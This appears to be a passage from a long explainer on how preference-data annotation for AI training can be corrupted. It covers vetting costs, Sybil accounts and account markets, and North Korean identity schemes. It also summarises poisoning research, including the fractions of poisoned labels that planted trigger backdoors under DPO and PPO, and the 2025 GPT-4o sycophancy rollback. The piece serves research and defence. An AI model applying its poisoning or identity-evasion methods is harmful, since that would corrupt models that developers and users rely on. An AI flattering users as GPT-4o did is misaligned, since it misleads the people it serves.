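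The filtered labels aren't necessarily better. The ratio penalizes annotators who rate a mild privacy question very differently from a serious violation, because this spreads out their ratings within the theme. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model. The ratings are also of prompts, while preference data compares answers, so the size of the effect could be quite different for preference data.

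The direction matters more for vetting, because a developer that kept only the consistent half would get a stricter idea of harm and might attribute the change to better quality control. Age, education, politics, personality and the other traits tested explained almost none of the variation in the ratio among 97 annotators, so the developer would have to hire people and look at their labels before making the same selection.

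### What a stricter check costs

In an example with invented numbers, 10,000 people apply to an annotation firm, and 100 of them are hostile. The firm uses a check that stops 60% of hostile applicants and wrongly rejects 3% of honest ones. It admits 40 hostile applicants and rejects 357 people, of whom 297, or about five in six, are honest.

A second check with the same error rates would help further, provided that its mistakes were independent of the first one's.

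| Hypothetical applicants | Honest | Hostile | Hostile share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any check | 9,900 | 100 | 1.0% |
| After one check | 9,603 | 40 | 0.41% |
| After a second, independent check | 9,315 | 16 | 0.17% |

Assuming the checks are independent probably overstates how many people they stop together. The 40 who passed an identity check may all be using their real names, in which case a second identity check would stop few of them.

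The 60% detection rate is also generous, at least for well-prepared applicants. No initial check can distinguish a hostile applicant with a genuine passport, a real degree and no criminal record from an honest one. If the check rejected such people at the same 3% rate as everyone else, it would admit 97 of the 100 hostile applicants and still turn away 297 honest ones. I haven't seen a firm publish either error rate, and the share of hostile applicants admitted would be hard to measure without knowing who they were.

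Screening deprives honest applicants who fail of a source of income and requires those who pass to give up a good deal of privacy. On 27 October 2026 noyb, a European data protection group, filed five legal complaints about Outlier. AFP's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale* reports that two were filed in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. According to noyb, more than 900,000 freelancers work through Outlier.

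In complaints against Scale AI, the privacy group noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers follow people while they work, some recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds (Reuters, *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, 2026). DiPLab, a Paris research collective, found that the recorded data could be used to reconstruct a video of a whole work session. noyb also objects that workers must repeatedly send Persona their identity documents and videos of their faces without explanation, and argues that this breaks EU rules on biometric data. According to the complaints, four workers who asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 got no answer.

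Scale AI rejected the claims the next day as "unfounded and inaccurate". In Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company says it told workers about its practices and got their consent. It also says it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people correctly. A spokesperson said contributors choose to use the separate screen-recording tool and switch it on themselves. The company also denied selling workers' personal data.

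Repeated face checks are more useful for vetting annotators than trackers are. Some of the trackers that noyb describes belong to Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn. Centrum.cz cautions that sending data to these companies doesn't prove that anyone used it for advertising, but it is hard to see how sending it would help Scale AI spot a dishonest annotator. Banning those trackers would probably not weaken screening, but a ruling against repeated face checks would weaken it more, since they are among the few checks that test whether the registered person still has the account.

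Scale AI's incentives may also work against its quality checks. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for DiPLab, told Reuters that workers described bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who worked all 24 hours without a break would have about seven minutes per task.

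## How can accounts that look independent be under common control?

Most of the checks described so far cover one applicant at a time, so ten accounts belonging to one person could each pass. In what computer scientists call a Sybil attack, someone gains influence in a system by running many false identities. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur argued that a large system can't prevent such attacks unless a trusted authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party.

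### Why strangers can't prove that they are different people

Douceur wrote about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files or run calculations for one another. These networks guard against faulty machines by giving the same job to several of them, but this fails if they are all one machine using different names. A developer that asks three annotators to judge the same pair of answers relies on the same safeguard.

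In Douceur's model, an entity is an actual participant and an identity is a name that a participant uses. An observer that only receives messages sees only identities. To find out whether two identities belong to different entities, the observer can ask a trusted authority, test the identities directly, or rely on what already accepted identities report.

A direct test has to require something that one entity could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. But a participant with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest one can solve ten puzzles in that minute and pass as ten participants. The observer must also test everyone at the same time. Otherwise one participant can take the tests one after another and collect an unlimited number of identities.

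Vouching fails in a similar way. If a newcomer needs five accepted participants to vouch for it, five colluding participants can let in as many false identities as they like. Even a single weak participant can exploit the rule if honest participants test newcomers at different times. With 100 honest participants, it can present itself to each group of five under a different name and gain 20 identities.

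These methods would work only if all participants had nearly equal resources, everyone tested everyone else at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeded the number of faulty participants in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large system, even though the model makes defense easier in other ways. For instance, messages always arrive and nobody can flood the network.

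One person can pass the screening for annotation work several times under different names, because the tests don't have to be taken at the same time. A skills test takes an hour, so an applicant who takes one each evening can have ten accounts within a fortnight. Working ten accounts is harder than opening them because each label takes time, but a fast worker, or one who lets a chatbot do the reading, could keep several going. Outlier's referrals are a mild form of vouching, although referred applicants still have to pass the other checks.

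When hostile people each run several accounts, a system can tolerate fewer of them. If training can tolerate 5% of accounts being hostile, and each hostile person runs ten accounts, it can tolerate only about 0.5% of people being hostile.

### How far an identity check solves the problem

Annotation firms can rely on the governments that issue passports and identity cards as a trusted authority, so Douceur's impossibility argument doesn't apply to them directly. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. The authority has to give each entity exactly one identity, and detect and revoke lost or stolen identities. Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each entity gets only one identity, which in practice takes a manual or in-person process.

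A passport office may verify identity well, but an annotation firm sees only an image of the passport, which may be forged, and can't be sure who uses the account after the face check. The government can revoke a stolen passport, but it won't know if someone has sold an Outlier login.

A firm would get closer to the survey's standard by comparing each new face and document with those of everyone already registered. IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026) describes two employees of one company who submitted photographs of Chinese identity cards when they were hired. The backs showed the same damage because both employees had photographed the same card. Each set of documents had been good enough to get someone hired, and the fraud became obvious only when investigators compared the two sets.

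Even a perfect comparison would cover only one firm's annotators. Someone can register under their own name with both Outlier and Mercor. A developer that buys from both firms and sees only account numbers will count that person as two annotators.

Phone numbers are even weaker evidence that accounts are independent. Douceur warned that a system relying on identifiers issued by someone else can lose its protection when the way they are issued changes for unrelated reasons. Phone numbers are now sold wholesale. A University of Cambridge index tracks the price and stock of fake accounts on hundreds of platforms, including Uber and Airbnb. The university reports that sellers can use one SIM card to verify accounts on hundreds of these platforms.

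### The market in annotation accounts

AlgorithmWatch followed Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade in annotation accounts. Members mentioned Outlier most often, but also sold accounts on CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific. The trade exists because the platforms pay by country, which makes a European or American account worth more than a Kenyan or Indian one. Some workers buy an account outright, while others work on an account that its registered owner keeps and split the pay with the owner. One Kenyan worker said the owner of a Canadian account was giving him 50% of the pay.

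A broker with a Kenyan phone number tried to recruit a reporter posing as a resident of Spain. The broker wanted to open an Outlier account with the reporter's name, address, phone number and identity document, and claimed to get ten accounts a day ready for work. The reporter stopped when Outlier asked for the document, so it's unknown whether the account would have passed. The adverts probably overstate the supply of accounts. Another seller took $100 from the reporters for an account, then demanded $50 more and never delivered it.

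The closest evidence of one person controlling many annotation accounts is an unconfirmed claim by a Kenyan who told AlgorithmWatch that he managed a team of workers. He said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts as fraudulent and that he couldn't work out how it had detected them. He also claimed to be a project lead at Remotasks, which AlgorithmWatch thought unlikely because the company had already left Kenya.

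If the number is right, he had as many accounts as OpenAI had contractors for all of InstructGPT. Forty accounts would be a negligible share of the 900,000 freelancers that noyb attributes to Outlier, but 10% of a project with 400 annotators. It isn't known whether his accounts were ever active at the same time or on the same project.

He seems to have controlled who could log in and who got paid, but let his workers choose between answers. If so, the 40 accounts were not yet under common control in the sense that matters most for preference data, because nobody was directing the labels. He could have started directing them at any time by messaging his team, and neither the registrations nor the login records would have changed.

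The trade extends well beyond the groups that AlgorithmWatch joined. Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts, according to the extracts in Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged them. Business Insider also saw internal documents showing that Scale AI had been fighting fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years and had tried to reduce cheating by barring users in some countries from projects.

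AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be sure that the people who register are the people who do the work. Outlier did not answer directly. It said every contributor must first pass identity verification, that it also uses "real-time behavioral signals and fraud detection", and that it promptly investigates flagged accounts and deactivates them where necessary. An Outlier worker in Germany told AlgorithmWatch that the company had begun banning significantly more people, which fits the team leader's complaint.

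The motive in all of these cases is money. None of the buyers, brokers or team leaders showed any interest in what a model learns from the labels, and people who depend on an account for income have a good reason to label well. One worker said that other people were suspended for poor work. This is fairly reassuring for a developer worried about sabotage by the people now in the market, but a saboteur could still buy access, since a broker who sells it to anyone with $70 is unlikely to ask what the buyer wants it for.

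### North Korean remote workers

North Korea runs the best-documented schemes of this kind, though in work other than annotation. Its workers take remote jobs abroad under false identities and pass their wages to the state. GitLab, a company that hosts software code, found several teams' records in private projects on its site and banned the accounts. Biometric Update's *Github reveals how North Korean hackers create synthetic identities to infiltrate businesses* mistakenly attributes GitLab's report to GitHub, a competitor.

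One team had at least 135 synthetic identities, with invented names, generated faces and fake passports. By the team's own records, just over 40% of its attempts to pass identity verification worked. The records date from September 2024, early in the project, and appear to concern professional networking sites. An annotation platform that asks for live video might well stop more of these identities. But Outlier asks applicants for a LinkedIn profile, so a persona that already has a verified professional profile would have an advantage.

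A 40% pass rate is much worse for the defender than it sounds, because a failed applicant can try again. If each attempt has a 0.4 chance of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is

1 - (1 - 0.4)³ = 1 - 0.216 = 0.784

or about 78%. GitLab did not report how often repeat attempts succeeded, so this is an illustration and not a measurement. The same calculation shows how much a stricter check would help.

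| Chance of passing per attempt | At least one pass in 3 attempts | At least one pass in 10 attempts | Average attempts needed for 10 accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 78% | 99% | 25 |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 100 |
| 3% | 9% | 26% | 333 |

A stricter check makes each account more expensive, but it doesn't limit how many a persistent group can get. The firm can do better by making the outcomes of a group's attempts depend on one another. If it keeps a record of the devices, faces and document templates from failed applications, later attempts may fail for the same reason as the first. In the extreme case, where every attempt by a group has the same outcome, its chance of success stays at 40% however often it tries.

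GitLab also describes an operator who worked alone and had at least 21 personas, based on real people in five countries. For five of the eight American identities, the operator had edited their own photograph into stolen documents. A platform that compared the faces on all its accounts would have had a good chance of connecting those five, but much less chance of connecting the 135 synthetic identities, whose faces the team had made by combining photographs of different people.

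GitLab also found that North Korean operators use some of their personas to write reviews and testimonials for other personas. This is an example of Douceur's vouching problem, since the operators can use each accepted persona to vouch for the next.

Other records show that a persona may not correspond to a single person. A manager in Beijing ran a cell of seven other workers and had login credentials for each of their computers. The cell kept samples of each persona's writing style so that one member could take over another's project. A client who hired three of its personas could have been dealing with one person or several, and the manager could have changed the work of all three.

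Interviews offer little protection if someone other than the interviewee does the work. McKenzie (2026), in *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations*, describes a cell that recruits "callers" for their spoken English to attend interviews and client meetings while other members do the technical work. The cell had nine active operatives and a shared workbook with about 1,200 planned identities, or more than 130 per operative. Most of these identities probably existed only in the workbook, since its list of birthdays was hundreds of rows longer than its list of names. McKenzie also believes that a US staffing agency acts as a front for the cell and places its members with clients. Such a front would be a serious problem for annotation firms that let business partners set up accounts for their own people, because the partner responsible for vetting could be supplying the false identities.

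Real people often help with the formal checks. Help Net Security's *Elite members of North Korean society fake their way into Western paychecks* summarises research by the security groups IBM X-Force and Flare, which found that collaborators pass background checks, show identification and supply tax details on behalf of North Korean IT workers. Heiner's *From North Korean IT Workers to IT Recruiters* describes a shift towards systematically recruiting such people for their freelance platform accounts as well as their identities. Some of these people don't know whom they are helping.

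GitLab noticed, however, that two operators looking for helpers would accept people who only hosted a laptop, without lending an identity or attending meetings. It infers that checks on devices and network locations may now obstruct these workers more than identity checks do. The evidence is one conversation, but it suggests that a firm with a limited budget might gain more by monitoring where accounts connect than by asking for another document.

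You can't tell much about who controls an account from the quality of its work. Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025) cites a Google executive who said that one employer, when warned that an employee was probably a North Korean impostor, replied, "You guys better be right, because that is my best guy."

One operation can also work for many clients at once. When an applicant tried to infiltrate Nisos, a company that investigates this kind of fraud, Nisos sent a laptop rigged with a camera to the delivery address. Mascellino (2026), in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, reports that the laptop arrived in a closet full of machines. Nisos found about 40 devices on the network, about 20 of them in use, and several personas employed by different companies. Such an operation could work for several annotation firms that sell to one developer,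 and each firm would see only its own few accounts.

### Could this happen in annotation work?

A United Nations panel found that North Koreans in Russia and the United Arab Emirates had used the freelance site Upwork in 2021 and 2022 while hiding their nationality, according to NK News' *North Korean IT workers sell their skills on freelance platform Upwork*. The panel also alleged that they had hired Russians to open accounts for them. OpenAI and Anthropic both hired annotators through Upwork for their early datasets. But the known North Korean cases involve technology work such as building apps. Nothing suggests that any of these people rated answers from a model, and no public report appears to document a North Korean team labelling preference data.

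Annotation may pay well enough to attract North Korean IT workers. Help Net Security reports that one such worker may earn more than $300,000 a year, but GitLab's records for the Beijing cell show about $14,000 per member per quarter, or $56,000 a year. One of the annotation accounts for sale in AlgorithmWatch's investigation supposedly paid $35 an hour. If the seller was telling the truth and there was enough work, 2,000 hours would have earned about $70,000, slightly more than the Beijing cell's average.

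The schemes also appear to be spreading to new jobs. IntelFusions describes an investigation in which the five suspected North Korean workers held jobs in sales, marketing and medicine as well as IT. According to Digi24's *„Mini-armata” de angajați falși a lui Kim Jong Un a invadat Europa* ("Kim Jong Un's 'mini-army' of fake employees has invaded Europe"), Amazon's security chief says that North Korean applicants increasingly target jobs in AI and machine learning. He presumably means engineering jobs, which give access to code and company systems that annotators rarely see.

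Accounts change hands so easily that it seems more likely than not that some North Korean workers have tried annotation for the money. Concluding that they have tried to influence a model would require much more evidence. The GitLab records contain income targets and performance reviews, and some workers also steal data or extort their employers, but no published case involves a plan to bias training data. The schemes are relevant here because they show that a disciplined group can maintain dozens of identities for years, which a group with other aims would also need to do.

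### Coordination that nobody controls

Separate people can also produce coordinated labels without faking their identities. The simplest way is to share an answer sheet, a list of tasks with the answers that reviewers accepted. The two annotators in the earlier example, who are each right 80% of the time, normally agree on 68% of items. If they copy the same sheet for 30% of the items and judge the rest separately, their agreement rises to about 78%. Whoever wrote the sheet has decided the copied labels, though the annotators may regard it as a study aid.

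A well-meaning team leader can also make many accounts change their labels together. After a client rejects a batch, a leader at an annotation firm might tell 30 people to choose the shorter answer whenever two are close. The developer, who may never see the message, would see 30 accounts change overnight, just as it would if a hostile controller had given the order.

People who have never met can give coordinated answers if they rely on chatbots. The contractor who told 凤凰网 that she had turned to chatbots under time pressure was working alone, and as far as she knew, so was everyone else who did it. Help Net Security reports that North Korean workers routinely run their tasks through ChatGPT. These cases show that some people doing paid remote work, including annotation, use chatbots to do it, but not how common this is when the task is to compare two answers.

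Annotators who secretly use the same chatbot can make a majority vote much less accurate, even if the chatbot is as accurate as a person. Suppose five annotators judge each pair, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If two of them instead enter the choice of the same chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to about 90%. With three chatbot users it falls to 80%, because the chatbot's choice always wins, whatever the other two annotators choose.

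The chatbot's mistakes would also be consistently biased if, for example, it preferred long answers or a particular political framing. When its maker releases a new version, the labels of everyone who consults it may change on the same day. An investigator could easily mistake this for a conspiracy, especially if the affected annotators come from different countries and have no visible connection.

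Honest or merely poor annotators can leave the same technical traces as a fraud ring. People in one office share a network address, and friends who refer each other may have similar educations and work the same hours. Ukoh (2026), in *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle*, writes that thousands of Nigerians opened accounts after TikTok videos explained how to get around Outlier's location rules, and that Outlier responded by freezing accounts and demanding government identification. The piece is an opinion column and gives no source for its numbers. If it is broadly right, thousands of accounts looked suspicious in the same way because their owners had watched the same videos, and Outlier's response also locked out annotators who had been working quietly for months.

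Several people can also share one account. AlgorithmWatch reports that family members in online gig work sometimes use a single account and complete tasks whenever one of them is free. A developer that counts accounts will then underestimate how many annotators it has. It may also conclude that one annotator is careless when in fact a mother and her son sincerely disagree about which of two answers is better.

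## Could one annotator or a small group bias a model?

One annotator among several hundred probably can't change a model's general behavior. A few people could have much more influence if they supply a large share of the labels, write their own prompts, or label most of the pairs on one subject. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupt, or poison, a share of a preference dataset (the poisoned fraction), train a model on the dataset, and measure what changes.

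### The early experiments

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a hostile annotator who wants to plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Rando and Tramèr used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and about 42,500 of Anthropic's comparisons, in which annotators had picked the less harmful of two answers. In a random subset of these comparisons, they added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

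Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. At 4%, accuracy fell to about 30%. On prompts without the trigger, the reward model stayed as accurate as before, even with 10% of the data poisoned, so a developer that ran only its usual tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

Changing the chatbot itself took about ten times as much poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage, and found that around 5% of the data had to be poisoned for the backdoor to survive. During PPO the language model writes its own answers, so a poisoned reward model can only reward a harmful answer if the language model happens to write one. Smaller fractions were enough when the model trained for longer or the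 attack covered a single harmful topic.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a particular company, group or organisation, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, in a positive or negative light without using a trigger. They added 2,000 planted pairs to about 44,000 of Anthropic's comparisons (4.6%) and 3,500 to a dataset of 349,000 comparisons derived from Reddit votes (1%). They used models from Google's FLAN-T5 family. With Anthropic's data, poisoning increased how often the reward model preferred the planted answers to the originally preferred ones from 22% to 88%. With the Reddit data, the increase was from 65% to 90%. The second increase was smaller because the clean reward model already preferred the planted answers most of the time, probably because a language model had written them and Reddit users had written the others.

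Baumgärtner and colleagues then had the language model write 32 answers to each prompt and trained it on the one the reward model scored highest. In most of their experiments, one round of this doubled the frequency of the mentions the attacker wanted. But their attacker supplied new answers as well as choosing between them, which an annotator who only compares two given answers can't do.

Several other studies from this period concern flipped labels. In RankPoison, Wang and colleagues flipped the labels on selected pairs so that the reward model favoured longer answers, and the finished model wrote longer answers. Wu and colleagues found that, in the case most favourable to the attacker, flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to steer a reward model towards a chosen outcome. In PoisonBench, Fu and colleagues tested 22 models in eight scenarios and found that larger models weren't reliably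 more resistant.

Pathmanathan and colleagues reported that poisoning 0.5% of the data could plant a backdoor in a model trained with DPO, while PPO required at least 4%. This makes sense, since DPO has no separate reward model that the poisoned data must corrupt first. But the 0.5% figure assumes an attacker who selects which pairs to corrupt, so an annotator who labels whatever pairs they are given would need to corrupt more.

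### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Newer work makes DPO look more vulnerable to randomly placed poison than the early experiments suggested, and PPO less so. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, trained Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They poisoned the example answers used for fine-tuning, the preference data, or both, and measured how often the finished model gave a harmful answer when the trigger was present. For the smallest Qwen3 model trained with DPO, they found:

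| Poisoned share of fine-tuning refusals | Poisoned share of preference pairs | Harmful answers with trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues placed the poison at random, so the second and third rows most closely match a hostile annotator who can add a trigger to prompts but can't choose among other people's labels.

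They describe the fourth row as splitting a fixed budget of 1.5% between two stages, but the two percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. The fine-tuning data contained 4,500 refusals, so 0.5% is about 22 examples. If they used the same 42,500 or so comparisons as Rando and Tramèr, 1% of the preference pairs is about 425. The split attack therefore needed roughly 450 poisoned examples, while the attack that poisoned only preference pairs, at 1.5%, needed about 640 and worked slightly less well. A person who both writes example answers and compares them, as InstructGPT's contractors did, could do more damage than the size of either job suggests.

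Sanderson and colleagues found that, with PPO, poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect unless the fine-tuning data was poisoned too, and even then the smallest model was resistant. This casts some doubt on the older 5% threshold, because Rando and Tramèr had also poisoned the fine-tuning data. But they said their attack worked without that step, and the two papers differ in models and settings, so we can't tell which result is more typical. If Sanderson and colleagues are right, an annotator who only compares answers may be unable to plant a backdoor through PPO even with 5% of the labels.

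Two papers from October 2026 suggest that the attacker's aim matters as much as the fraction of the data that is poisoned. *DPOison-VL* (2026) trained a vision-language model with DPO on data that was 8% poisoned. On two of the three tasks, the attack was already strong after the second pass through the data and stayed strong through the fifth despite the additional training, while ordinary accuracy remained high.

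An appendix to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a weaker effect in an experiment where 10% of the DPO pairs rewarded answers with a negative attitude towards AI. Both models learned to prefer the planted answer on nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but this carried over only partly to their replies to new prompts. The paper suggests this may be because DPO widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers without necessarily making the chosen one likely. Experiments that only check which answer a model prefers may therefore overstate how much its behaviour has changed.

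Sanderson and colleagues also point out that training based on automatic checks, as for mathematics and code, has no outside labels to corrupt.

### A fixed number of labels or a fixed share?

Recent papers seem to conflict on whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of labels. A developer can protect itself by buying more labels from honest people only if the attacker needs a fixed share.

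*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) supports the view that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned samples, whatever the size of the dataset. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest dataset was more than 40 times as big as the smallest. Anthropic, which took part in the research, cautions that these were simple backdoors for low-stakes behaviour. The main experiments poisoned web-style documents, and a smaller set showed the same pattern in fine-tuning, but none involved preference labels.

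Theoretical work suggests the opposite. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, May 2026) summarises a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker adding new preference pairs needs a number of them that grows in proportion to the dataset's original size. The paper then analyses an attacker who can only flip existing labels.

They studied a simplified form of DPO in which the model scores answers by adding up fixed features. Training stops when the labels' pulls on the model cancel out. Suppose an attacker wants training to stop at a particular target model. At that point the honest labels pull away from the target with some total strength G, and each flipped label can counter at most 2β of it, where β is the constant that DPO places in front of its log ratio. The attacker therefore needs at least

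number of flips ≥ G/(2β)

If G is 10 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 50 flips. If the developer doubles the dataset with similar honest labels, G roughly doubles to 20 and the attacker needs at least 100 flips, the same share of the dataset. The formula gives only a minimum. Flips can only push in directions that the existing pairs allow, so there may be no set of flips that reaches the target.

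These results are compatible because the attacks have different aims. An attacker who wants to change a model's general behaviour has to outvote the honest labels that bear on it, so the more honest labels there are, the more malicious ones the attacker needs. Adding honest data doesn't help against a secret trigger, because that data contains almost nothing about the trigger for the attacker to outvote.

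A small group of annotators could reverse the majority opinion on a narrow subject by changing very little of the dataset. In a made-up dataset of a million pairs, 1,000 concern one disputed subject, and 730 of those labels favour the first of two positions. Switching 231 of them, or 0.023% of the dataset, reverses the majority. Adding nine million pairs on other subjects would not change the number of labels an attacker has to switch, but adding 9,000 honest pairs on the disputed subject would raise it about tenfold if they split the same way.

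If tasks are assigned at random, an annotator would need to label about 32% of the whole dataset to have 231 of the 730 votes to switch. One who made 4% of the labels would see only about 40 of the 1,000 pairs. The risk is much greater when a developer sends all the questions on one subject, or in one language, to the same few specialists.

### Annotators who exaggerate

The experiments assume an attacker who wants to do harm, whereas a strategic annotator only wants the model to suit their own taste. Kleine Buening and colleagues call a training method strategyproof if no annotator can expect to get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other annotators report. They show that two existing methods that try to account for people's different preferences are not strategyproof.

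One of these methods picks the model with the highest total benefit to all annotators. The paper's example has two annotators and two possible answering styles for the model, A and B. Suppose the first annotator cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Style A scores 0.5 on each, while style B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth.

| Style | Benefit to first annotator | Benefit to second annotator | True total | Total if the first annotator lies |
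| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both annotators are honest, the method chooses style A. But the first annotator can pretend to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity. Style A then appears worthless to them, so its total falls to 0.5 and the method chooses style B. The lie raises the first annotator's benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves the second with none.

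One strategic annotator can do the most damage with a version of the same trick. Suppose 99 of 100 annotators want accurate answers, and one would gain a tiny amount from a different style that also happens to be full of tables. Nobody cares about tables, but the one annotator claims to care about them as strongly as the method allows. The method then switches to the style with tables, and the group loses almost all of the benefit.

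This works only if each of the 99 holds a preference just 1/99 as strong as the strongest that the method accepts, so that one extreme claim can match all of them together. The example validly proves that there's no guarantee, but the group of annotators is unusual, and the lie would fail if the 99 cared even twice as much about accuracy.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any fully strategyproof method, meaning one where no annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences, can in the worst case deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable benefit with k annotators. For 40 annotators, that's 2.5%. The proof relies on a classic theorem about elections, under which a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one fixed voter's choice or only ever choose between two fixed options. They also propose a median-based method that avoids this loss by giving up a little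 strategyproofness.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) studies the usual practice of pooling all preference labels without tracking who made them. Its result makes this practice look less open to exaggeration. Under the paper's assumptions, the trained model benefits people exactly as much, on average, as a system that answers each question by drawing an annotator at random and following that person's choice. If annotators always pick the answer they prefer, even when the preference is slight, this system is strategyproof, meaning that no annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences.

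In the brevity example, the first annotator prefers style B and votes for it. The second votes for style A. The model then uses each style half the time, which gives the first annotator an average benefit of 0.625. They can't raise this, because a vote for B counts the same however strongly they prefer it, and voting for A would lower their benefit.

The result depends on conditions that real annotation only partly meets. The questions in training have to match those users ask, and people's preferences have to be a weighted sum of fixed features. Annotators also have to be perfectly consistent. They aren't, so someone with only a slight preference can still gain by voting for it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the guarantee becomes approximate as choices become less consistent.

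Strategyproofness also doesn't protect against a hostile annotator. It removes the reward for lying about one's preferences, but an annotator paid by someone else to vote for B will still do so, with as much influence as their share of the labels gives them.

### What one user's ratings can do

Users who rate a chatbot's answers have less access than annotators, since they aren't screened or paid and the developer mixes their ratings with many others. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single user could still change a model for everyone. Their simulated user could write prompts and click thumbs up or down, but couldn't write the answers. The user wrote prompts that sometimes led the model to give a false or unsafe answer, then rated those answers up.

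The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 2,000 training examples, 200 of which came from the attacker. The training method was KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from good or bad ratings of individual responses. On multiple-choice questions, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's general knowledge scores barely changed.

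The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings can't cancel the attack because they have little to do with the attacker's subject. This fits the distinction between narrow and general aims.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. The model used an insecure coding pattern in 60% of its solutions, but it didn't repeat the invented facts or the false news even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues describe the effect under DPO as comparable, but their figures are much smaller, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for written answers.

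In another version of the experiment, the attacker could put text directly into the training data. With the same 200 poisoned examples, the model gave the false answer to 93% of open-ended questions. Letting the attacker write answers made far more difference than any change in the number of ratings.

The best-known case of ratings changing a commercial model involved no attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that month that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In May it added that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. We can't infer from this how much one user can do, because a great many people gave those ratings. But it shows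 that a taste shared by people who had never met could change the tone of a leading model, and that OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop it.

### How much of the data one annotator controls

A person's share of the full dataset is their share of the outside labels multiplied by the share of all pairs that outside annotators label. If 20 people supply 80% of the outside labels, as in Anthropic's early pool, each supplies an average of 4% of those labels. If 500 people share the work equally, each supplies 0.2%, and three acting together supply 0.6%. The share of all pairs that outside annotators label is unknown, so the table uses three possible values.

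| Outside share of all pairs | One of the 20 heavy contributors | One of 500 equal contributors | Three of the 500 together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 4% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 0.04% | 0.12% |

In the top row, one heavy contributor controls more than the 1.5% to 2% that Sanderson and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor through DPO. In the bottom row, even three ordinary contributors are well below the smallest fraction in any of these experiments. Reaching 1.5% with ordinary contributors would take 38 of the 500. The Kenyan team leader with 40 accounts, whose case is unconfirmed, would just reach that share if all his accounts had been on one such project and he had dictated every label.

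These figures are upper limits because they assume the annotator corrupts every label. An annotator who did that would disagree with colleagues so often that even a crude check would catch them. If a heavy contributor corrupts one label in ten, their poisoned fraction falls from 4% to 0.4% in the top row and from 0.8% to 0.08% in the bottom row.

Adding three people's shares also assumes that they want the same thing. Sanderson and colleagues tested two attackers who used different triggers at different stages of training and didn't know about each other. The triggers had separate effects, and when both appeared in a prompt, the one from the later stage dominated. Three hostile annotators who haven't agreed on a plan are better thought of as three attackers with 0.2% each than as one with 0.6%.

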